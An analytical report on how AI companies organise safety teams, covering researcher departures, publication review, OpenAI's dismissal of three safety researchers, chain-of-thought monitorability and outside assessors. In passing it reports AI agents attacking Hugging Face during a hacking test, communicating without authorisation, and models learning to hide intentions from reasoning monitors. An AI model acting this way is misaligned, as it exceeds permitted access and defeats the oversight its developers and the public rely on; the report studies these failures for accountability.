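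Some safety researchers may have left OpenAI because they had better offers. Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion, about $100 million per employee, and John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic. People were also leaving OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety teams. By September, only three of its 11 founders remained, Fortune (2024) reported, though those exits were spread over almost nine years. A fair test would compare departures among safety researchers with those among equally experienced colleagues over the same months, but neither Kokotajlo nor OpenAI gave Goldman such a comparison. Better offers are also hard to separate from a lack of influence as reasons for leaving, since a safety researcher may join a competitor because she expects people there to listen to her.

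The other rival explanation is a dispute over strategy. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for a long time, and Kokotajlo had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis, so neither man needed a colleague's departure to persuade him. Axios wrote in May that the exits were at least as likely to be the last of the dissent over the company's strategy of moving fast as a sign of a larger divide. If that were the whole explanation, the departures should soon have stopped, but eight more people left by late August. Some of them may have shared Leike's objections and taken longer to find another job.

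The strategy dispute probably explains the first resignations better than the loop. The loop is a plausible reason why others followed, but Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who left, and most of them have given no public reason in these accounts. He also said that some researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. A company that wants to keep such people could replace a departing safety leader with someone of equal rank before the next compute budget, so that the team has an advocate in the negotiations.

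## Limits on publishing and on talking to outside researchers

If managers ignore a safety researcher's finding, she may still be able to publish it or discuss it with someone at a university, a nonprofit or a rival company, but in most cases she needs permission first.

Suppose a safety researcher discovers that a common way of training models to give tidy explanations also teaches them to leave mistakes out of their written reasoning. She writes an internal note and turns it into a draft paper. Managers, lawyers, security staff and the press office may want to read the draft, and any of them might ask her to cut details or wait until after a launch. Calling an outside specialist is quicker, but she has to know which details she may mention.

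If the note stays in a restricted folder, another team at her own company may adopt the same training method next month. If the company refuses to publish the paper, its rivals may repeat the mistake, and customers and governments never learn that the reasoning they rely on is incomplete. She also loses the chance to learn whether her test was flawed. In a post on outside testing, OpenAI similarly writes that outside assessors provide additional protection against "self-confirmation".

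Rival companies can sometimes exchange findings directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This exchange was comparatively easy because both companies had already released the models.

### Review before publication

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left the company in October 2024. In his post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also left because he wanted to be less biased than he could be as an employee.

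In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made its review of research papers stricter. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than other models. One said the company had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company doesn't block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. They also said the changes spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved.

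An embargo can be harmless for a theory paper. But if a paper reports a fault in a current model, the company may replace that model during a six-month embargo, and the paper will then describe a product that few people use.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, according to people close to the matter. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, told colleagues that the economics team was under growing pressure to act as an advocate for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and broadened the team's work. This is weaker evidence about safety teams, because a gloomy forecast about jobs embarrasses a company in a different way from a fault in its model. But in both cases, the company's own employees decide whether to approve a paper that would embarrass it.

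Counting published safety papers would not show how strict these reviews are. A company that publishes 50 papers may have blocked no others or 20, and researchers who expect a paper to be blocked may never write it.

Anthropic has been unusually open about one set of redactions. It invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

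The second reason is a real safety concern, but it supports the same cuts as the first, so an outsider who sees only the redacted report can't tell which reason explains a particular gap.

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is true of any fault that stays inside the company, because there is no outside victim to report it. It is slightly too strong as a general claim, since Hugging Face announced the July 2026 breach of its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

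### The work of the three dismissed researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had jobs that involved people outside the company.

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI to study chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is about to do. He helped investigate why monitorability fell in OpenAI's Astra models, and he was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI co-led work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. At OpenAI he tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on monitorability. These descriptions come from the three researchers'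 own letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with co-authors at several rival companies. They argued that readable reasoning gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and that companies should preserve it.

In the summer of 2026, Korbak and Balesni each dealt with the same outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Wall Street Journal, people at OpenAI disagreed about the scope of METR's work. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak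 on the team working with METR. He says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Greenblatt had drafted one proposal, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

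### The leak investigation

On September 1, The Information published its story about the design of Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. OpenAI's security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

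Each of them describes a somewhat different explanation.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through channels the company had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages, as they did with Korbak | He had permission for the contact, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
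| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes Korbak's account of what he was told. All three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, were not the source of the Astra story, and don't know who was. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

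In its first public statement, which thezvi reprints, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They said the company had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and never dismisses anyone for that. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes OpenAI's phrase "pattern of misconduct" and notes that the company has not published the details.

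### Weighing the two accounts

Some of the record supports OpenAI, which had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from these employees. Korbak had written on social media that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang had helped inspire a petition calling for slower AI development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. If the company had wanted to punish people for signing, it could have punished many others.

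OpenAI also had a serious reason to look for leaks, because someone appeared to have disclosed information about one of its most valuable designs. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a person accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Disappearing messages make such a search much harder, because an investigator can't establish what they contained. Employee confidentiality is also a normal reason not to publish the findings.

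The researchers can point out that all three of them had pressed for outside oversight, readable reasoning or slower development, and that they lost their jobs on the same day, during a dispute about what outsiders could see. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Using disappearing messages doesn't show that anyone leaked anything. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone steals a phone.

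Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have a written rule that staff must use approved channels, and the researchers may be right that colleagues and managers had long tolerated exceptions. In that case, the researchers broke a rule while following normal practice, and it is unclear why OpenAI enforced it against them. The company also questioned other employees, but nobody has reported how their conduct differed from the researchers'.

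After the Journal's report, Balesni suggested a more ordinary explanation, writing that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation combined with "paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. An outsider would need more information to choose between these explanations, including at least what rules were in force in August, what the investigators found about each person, and how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal, none of which is public.

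A partial precedent is OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he believes the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Unlike Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who say they are left guessing, Aschenbrenner knew which document was at issue and could argue publicly about whether it was sensitive.

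Other employees may draw conclusions from the dismissals without knowing whose account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of staff. Still, such fear would be reasonable given the known facts, because an employee who reads both statements would learn that contact with an outside researcher featured in three dismissals and still not know what conduct to avoid.

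### The letter's requests and OpenAI's answers

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They made three requests.

They asked OpenAI to keep its public commitment to place outside assessors within the company, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for giving METR and others less access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts, and in November it announced agreements with four organisations. The three consider the terms a retreat from Sam Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access", according to thezvi. Balesni recalls that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after such a pledge. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that such arrangements have no standards yet and that the company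 expects to deepen them (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The letter makes a fairly strict demand on monitorability: as long as companies rely on reading a model's reasoning for safety, the three wrote, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI", and listed the company's research on the subject. A research leader's memo to staff went further, saying the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. But neither the public statement nor the published part of the memo contains a promise to abandon a design that makes reasoning harder to read. A company can support an industry-wide commitment and still continue with such a design until its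 rivals sign up.

Finally, the researchers asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to clarify how they may work with outside safety organisations. They also wanted the letter circulated among employees. The October 9 statement, which Financial Express reprints, reaffirmed the culture of open debate and noted that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside groups. It did not explain how those researchers know they are within the rules.

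### Why monitorability research needs secret designs

In March 2025, OpenAI published tests in which a second AI system watched a model do programming tasks. According to a summary in Exame's *OpenAI demitiu pesquisadores após investigar chats no Signal, diz jornal* (2026), the second system caught more misbehaviour when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The researchers warned against training a model not to write down bad intentions, because the model may learn to hide them and still misbehave.

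This visibility depends partly on the model's architecture. A typical language model produces one word or piece of a word at a time, rereading its text before continuing, so writing down intermediate results helps it solve problems that take many steps. A designer could instead let the model pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, which researchers call recurrence or, when it replaces readable reasoning, "neuralese". The numbers can carry more information than a word, which might make the model more capable, but people can't read them.

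A researcher can measure some of the effect without seeing the design. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer catches 60 of 100 planted attempts at cheating from a model's actions alone, and 95 when it can also read the model's reasoning. If reading a new model's reasoning raises the number only from 60 to 70, that reasoning is much less informative. OpenAI has released monitorability tests, but outsiders need access to the model and its full reasoning to use them.

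Researchers can run such a test only after the model is built, and it doesn't explain the result. If a change in training caused the drop, the company may be able to reverse it, but if the architecture is the cause, the company might have to start again with a different model. To tell these causes apart, or to predict the effect before training starts, a researcher needs to know how much computation the model does between written words and what it passes forward besides text. Those details would also be very valuable to a rival.

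The conflict is worse when several companies try to agree on a limit. A precise agreement has to describe what it forbids, and a company that proposes banning a technique gives rivals a reason to think it works. Balesni could remove OpenAI's secrets from his proposal, but the more technical detail he took out, the harder it would be for another company to tell whether the proposal covered its own design.

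Secrecy can also help people who want to preserve monitorability. The three researchers wrote that the story in The Information had undermined their work on agreed limits between companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A company that believes a competitor already benefits from a less readable design has more reason to build one and less reason to sign an agreement. A leak that informs the public about the danger of such models might therefore make companies more likely to build them. The researchers cite this as evidence that they had no motive to leak.

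One way around the problem is to base limits on what observers can detect and leave the design to each company. Around the beginning of December 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal along these lines. They suggested common limits on the capabilities of AI systems, and a company would have to meet criteria centred on monitorability before passing the first limit. They linked this to OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

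The proposal would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which is what monitors read. OpenAI published its models' scores over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Companies would have to tell one another less about their designs, provided that each lets someone trustworthy check its measurements.

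### What clear rules would specify

The dismissals show fairly precisely where rules for outside contact need to be clear. Korbak's case depends on which channel was used. A company that wants its staff to avoid Signal has to give them another secure way to reach outsiders and say how long both sides must keep the messages. Otherwise, during an urgent investigation, people will use whichever channel gets the fastest reply.

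Balesni's case depends on whether he had approval. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed the secrets himself. A better rule would name the person who checks a document before it leaves the company, require a written decision and set a deadline, such as two working days. The written record would protect the researcher if somebody later decided that a paragraph was sensitive, and protect the company if an employee claimed permission she never had. Somebody outside the project's chain of command should hear appeals, since a project lead who approves every disclosure can also block criticism of the project.

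The rules should also make clear what happens after a mistake. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. Wang says she made hers in good faith, and OpenAI has not said publicly why it disagrees, so other employees can't tell from her case which mistakes OpenAI will forgive.

Outside organisations need security rules as well. METR (2026) has published how it protects companies' confidential information. It escalates security alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours, brings in outside cybersecurity experts, and tests or audits its security at least once a year. A company could require similar precautions from any group that receives sensitive material, but a university researcher working alone would struggle to meet them and might get only the least sensitive findings.

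Of the published rules, those for outside assessors come closest to what the three asked for. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The table compares Anthropic's rules for METR, as Infobae and Reuters report them, with OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research, as thezvi, MPR News and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe them.

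| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Who may talk? | Employees, as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
| What may the company withhold? | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material it can't practically provide, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
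| What may the outsider publish? | Its conclusions, with narrow redactions that it may publicly criticise | Its conclusions, with redactions whose effect it may explain; claims from staff conversations need further support |

Anthropic's rule is easier for employees to follow. They can share information unless it falls into one of three categories, whereas OpenAI employees first have to find out whether they are on the list. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could stop the employee from mentioning something she doesn't want her managers to hear. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations help outside researchers find their blind spots.

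OpenAI lets Apollo publish what staff say only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the logs. This condition keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know. Apollo may still disclose that the company refused to confirm something.

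Anthropic's clearer rule excludes architecture, one of its three exclusions, which leaves an important gap for monitorability research. METR's contacts at the company can discuss a model's written reasoning but not the architectural details that would show why that reasoning had become harder to read. OpenAI's broader exception for intellectual property could have the same effect, depending on how the company applies it.

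Both sets of rules apply to chosen assessors. They don't cover whether a safety researcher may discuss a puzzling result with a friend at a university or a counterpart at a rival company. Whistleblowing policies cover another situation. OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy has separate sections on AI safety concerns, reporting outside the company and protection from retaliation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, had reviewed an earlier version and sent OpenAI its criticisms.

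A policy like this lets an employee report a danger, anonymously if she prefers. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. These rules are sensible for reporting wrongdoing, but most safety research starts with a strange result that may turn out to be nothing, and a researcher who only wants a second opinion on it has no wrongdoing to report. OpenAI could publish a short rule for conversations of this kind and name someone to answer questions about it within a day or two. This would take little effort and would address the part of the letter that OpenAI has not yet answered.

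## Moving safety researchers into model development

A company could remove several of these barriers at once by embedding its safety researchers in the teams that build models. An alignment researcher who joins the reinforcement learning team, for example, goes to its planning meetings, uses its code and tools, and helps write documents she would otherwise have to request. If an engineer proposes a way of grading the model's attempts that would reward cheating, she can point this out, and he may change it the same afternoon. If she worked on a separate team, she might not discover the problem until the model was finished.

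A safety researcher embedded in a training team may still report to a safety manager, who sets her priorities and reviews her work. Or she may transfer completely, so that the head of the training team decides what she does and whether she gets promoted. An executive could truthfully call either arrangement "integration", but after a complete transfer, objecting to the team's plans means objecting to her own boss.

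### What an embedded researcher can fix

OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack describes two problems that a safety researcher on the right team might have caught. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents also rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they kept reasoning. A safety researcher who helped run the test would have had the earlier scores, and could have asked the team to drop the 198 tasks or to give agents an acceptable way to report that a task looked impossible.

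The other problem arose in training. OpenAI trains some models to delegate parts of a task to other agents and exchange messages with them. It believes the unauthorised communication began because agents carried this behaviour over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. An alignment researcher who helped design the multi-agent training could have added practice tasks in which agents were supposed to ignore messages from unknown senders. This is easier to see after OpenAI's investigation, and she might not have thought of it at the time, but she would have had a much better chance than a colleague who first heard about the training months later.

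Embedding may also help safety researchers get compute and advance their careers. An embedded researcher can run her tests on the project's own processors instead of competing for them in the quarterly budget. If her fix goes into the model, her colleagues can see what she contributed to the launch. She also finds out quickly which of her ideas are practical. A method of monitoring a model's reasoning is of little use if it doubles the cost of training, and the engineers she works with can tell her that before she spends six months on it.

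### What the company can lose

A separate safety team can restrain engineers who are trying to build a more capable model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* accepts the case for putting the two groups together but asks who would then push back when the safest decision conflicts with a product release. An embedded researcher has less reason to push back if her manager is responsible for the launch date. She may also start to see the model as the engineers do, because she helped build it, likes the people a delay would hurt, and would prefer to believe that her fix worked.

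Long-term research is especially easy to lose. A company might move 25 researchers who studied how to control much more capable models into five product and training groups, with each researcher keeping one day a week for the old research. Together, those days would equal the time of five full-time researchers. But every group has launches to prepare, and the researchers would give up their research day first in the weeks before a launch. If such weeks take up half the year, the company is left with the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers. Even that figure overstates its research capacity, because the problem may need months of uninterrupted work and each of the 25 people is spending only a tenth of their time on it.

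Dangers can also go unnoticed when the evidence is split between groups. A researcher embedded in the hacking tests knows how well a model breaks into computers, and one embedded in training knows how often it ignores limits on what it may do. Neither result necessarily looks alarming alone, since the hacking test is supposed to measure hacking and most of the cheating in training is minor. The attack on Hugging Face required both hacking skill and disregard for limits. Someone has to combine the results to recognize that kind of danger, but the two researchers may rarely meet.

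A company can reduce these problems without giving up embedding. Researchers could keep a safety manager who decides on their reviews and pay, and return to the safety team after a year or so, before they become too attached to the project. A small central group could read the results from every project and do the long-term research. These measures require extra staff and bring back some of the meetings that embedding was meant to eliminate.

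### Superalignment and AGI Readiness, 2024

OpenAI reorganised its safety work at least five times between May 2024 and August 2026. When it disbanded the Superalignment team, it spread the roughly 25 members across its research groups. Axios reported that, according to the company, the change had begun weeks earlier and would integrate their work more deeply with the rest of its research. If that is right, OpenAI had decided on the move before Jan Leike resigned, and it was not simply a response to losing the team's leaders.

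OpenAI named John Schulman, a co-founder who had worked on training ChatGPT, as the scientific lead for alignment. He left for Anthropic in August, less than three months later, so the researchers had lost three leaders in one year. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by then. This is the closest thing to a public staff count, but it includes people outside the Superalignment team and comes from a former employee.

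The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, became responsible for part of the work, and that Brundage did not specify how OpenAI was redeploying the other staff. In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that he was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI was setting up. The company said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

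The usual argument for embedding hardly applies to a team like this, which judges whether a company is ready for AGI. It mostly needs executives to listen to it, and sitting beside the engineers does little to achieve that. Spreading the team's staff among other teams may have put some of them closer to model development, but it also left nobody responsible for the overall judgement.

### Mission Alignment, February 2026

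Sam Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. The team lasted about 16 months. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the members now had other roles.

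Descriptions of the team's job differ. Platformer writes that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek quotes a more technical description from OpenAI, which refers to keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo called it the apparent successor to Superalignment. If the seven mostly explained the mission to colleagues, moving them had little effect on how OpenAI built its models. If they did technical work, they may have become more useful working beside the engineers, but that depends on which teams they joined and what their new managers asked them to do.

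Achiam left OpenAI that July, after nine years of safety research. By then, outsiders had more trouble telling who was working on the largest risks. Tech Brew reported that when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety (work on dangers that could kill or permanently disempower humanity), a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply suggests that OpenAI no longer had an obvious team to send a journalist to, but it doesn't prove that nobody did such work, and the company still had a head of alignment.

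### One vice-president for research and safety, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been a vice-president of research and head of alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. WIRED reported the changes after seeing a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work had covered the alignment of models, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The reorganization was therefore a much larger change than the transfer of seven people in February.

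Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them much more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement reprinted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

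That is close to what safety researchers have asked for. A separate team that needs a week to test each model can't keep up if models arrive twice as often, and a researcher who has followed a model from the start can prepare her tests before it is finished. But the memo can also be read less favourably, as a sign that OpenAI was adapting its safety work to a release schedule it had no intention of slowing. Gizmodo considered both possibilities, noting that a young industry's safety checks may keep being needed in different places, and that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to launch products faster.

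The Hugging Face attack is limited evidence about the merger because it began on July 11, only a day after WIRED published its report. OpenAI staff had missed or misjudged the warnings of May and June under the old structure, so the merger did not cause those failures. They may even support the merger, since one leader over research and safety might have heard about the message board sooner. However, the research organisation already had a head of alignment, and the May observation still did not reach the people who led the response in July.

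Combining the two jobs also means that one person settles conflicts between them. In the dispute over METR's access that The Wall Street Journal reported, Glaese's concern for intellectual property and Tomek Korbak's concern for outside scrutiny were both reasonable. But Korbak was much more junior than Glaese. A head of safety could have argued Korbak's side as Glaese's equal.

The changes continued after the merger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that head of ethics Chloé Bakalar left after less than a year. It also cites a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a "messy reorganization". One Axios source called the recent executive departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, though many of the executives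 in the article did not work on safety. Even a sensible reorganisation takes time to work if so many people are learning new jobs at once.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its risk areas, such as biological and cyber risks, to senior staff within existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI that improves itself, according to TNW.

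An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW added the same denial to its article. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* called the changes "staff cuts", but TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

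In its denial, OpenAI says that Jain oversees all three subjects and calls her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". In principle, then, someone still has the whole picture, though she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. The team survives in a useful sense if she has a few people who compare results across the three subjects, but probably not if she has to combine three separate reports herself before a launch. OpenAI doesn't say in its short statement which arrangement it uses.

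TNW makes a fair case for the division, arguing that warnings can pile up in a central risk team without anyone acting on them and that its members may be far from the engineers who know the model. For this reason, many security organisations have moved specialists closer to the people who build systems. OpenAI also slowed work on its Astra model in early August because it could not rule out that the model's cyber skills had reached the highest risk level, so the company could still recognise a dangerous capability and act on it soon after the change. However, OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and the former Preparedness staff may have done most of the testing before their transfer.

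OpenAI treats other research teams similarly. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company broke up its robotics team in November 2026, moving the research under Chen and the applied work under company president Greg Brockman. OpenAI said its general models could now handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. It was also trying to concentrate on core projects before going public. Folding a safety team into research is therefore weak evidence that the company dislikes safety work in particular. But OpenAI's reason for breaking up the robotics team doesn't apply to safety, because a more capable general model can replace a specialised robot controller but creates more work for a risk team.

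### Named teams with work in training at Anthropic

Anthropic has kept alignment as a named research area, and its alignment researchers also work at several points in a model's development. The company says its checks include a monitorability assessment of major algorithmic changes before training, the 24-hour review before wide internal use and the automated audit before release.

Much of this work consists of scheduled checks by a separate group rather than full embedding. Researchers know in advance when they will get the model and what they have to decide, and they can do other work in between. But they may miss choices that engineers make between checks. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for instance, did not find the model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using it.

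Anthropic removed flawed login tasks from future training runs because of what staff noticed while training Mythos 5.1. The case shows what closer involvement can achieve, but Anthropic chose to publish it, and companies are less likely to describe cases where engineers heard a warning and carried on.

Anthropic also moved staff in the other direction, reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. The group was six times the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and moving it took people away from new products, an unusually visible sacrifice for a company. However, the move did not expand alignment research. Security engineers can stop an agent from getting out of its test environment, but they don't normally study why it tries to, and reliability work is mostly about keeping a service running. Judging the effect on safety would require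 knowing how many of the 150 went to security and how long they are staying.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has separate teams for long-term safety research and for safety work on its current models, but both are in one organisation. In a 2024 post, its AGI Safety and Alignment team described itself as part of a larger safety organisation led by Anca Dragan. That organisation also included Gemini Safety, which worked on safety training for the Gemini models. The long-term team also tested Gemini models for dangerous capabilities, so it had regular contact with current systems.

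This arrangement protects long-term research from launches better than dispersal does, because the researchers have their own managers and no product to finish. But they may develop a method that the Gemini staff never have time to try. A shared leader can make sure that somebody tries it if she has enough influence over how Google trains Gemini. The 2024 post is also the team's own description of itself, and Google may have changed the arrangement since.

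Meta went much further in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team. It moved most members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. A product group is a sensible place for people who look for biased or harmful answers, because they can fix problems before users see them. But Microsoft had also told its ethics and society team that more of the work would happen inside product teams, and about five months later it eliminated the rest of the team.

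Axios noted in 2024 that the companies that had spread out their safety and responsibility staff, including Google and Meta, all argued that the work should happen throughout the company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a say in decisions. These arguments are partly about different things, since a company can have safety specialists in every product group and still need someone in executive meetings to ask for more compute or a later launch.

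### Telling integration from dissolution

When a company announces that it is moving safety researchers into model development, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is integrating the team or gradually ending it. In both cases, the members have new managers and a spokesperson says that safety is now everyone's work. Outsiders can learn more later by looking for four things.

One named person should be responsible for safety work, and staff should know who it is. The person needs to be senior enough that those who set launch dates will listen. If that person leaves, the company should quickly appoint a replacement.

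A useful staff count compares how many people spend most of their time on safety before researchers move into model development and a year later. Counting everyone with some responsibility for safety would include engineers who attend one training course.

Safety researchers need a compute budget that can't be diverted to a product launch. Keeping them in a separate team doesn't guarantee this either. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, despite a public pledge of compute.

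**Safety work that changed a model** is the best evidence of the four because it concerns what the company built. For example, researchers might have got a training task removed, a design altered or a run delayed. This evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because a company can publish one success and leave out ten requests it refused.

The table applies these signs to the cases above. "Not public" means that neither the companies nor the press reports discussed here give a usable figure or name.

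| Case | Named owner | Staff numbers | Protected compute | Safety work that changed a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2024 | John Schulman, for under three months | About 25 before; not public after | Not public | None known to result from the move |
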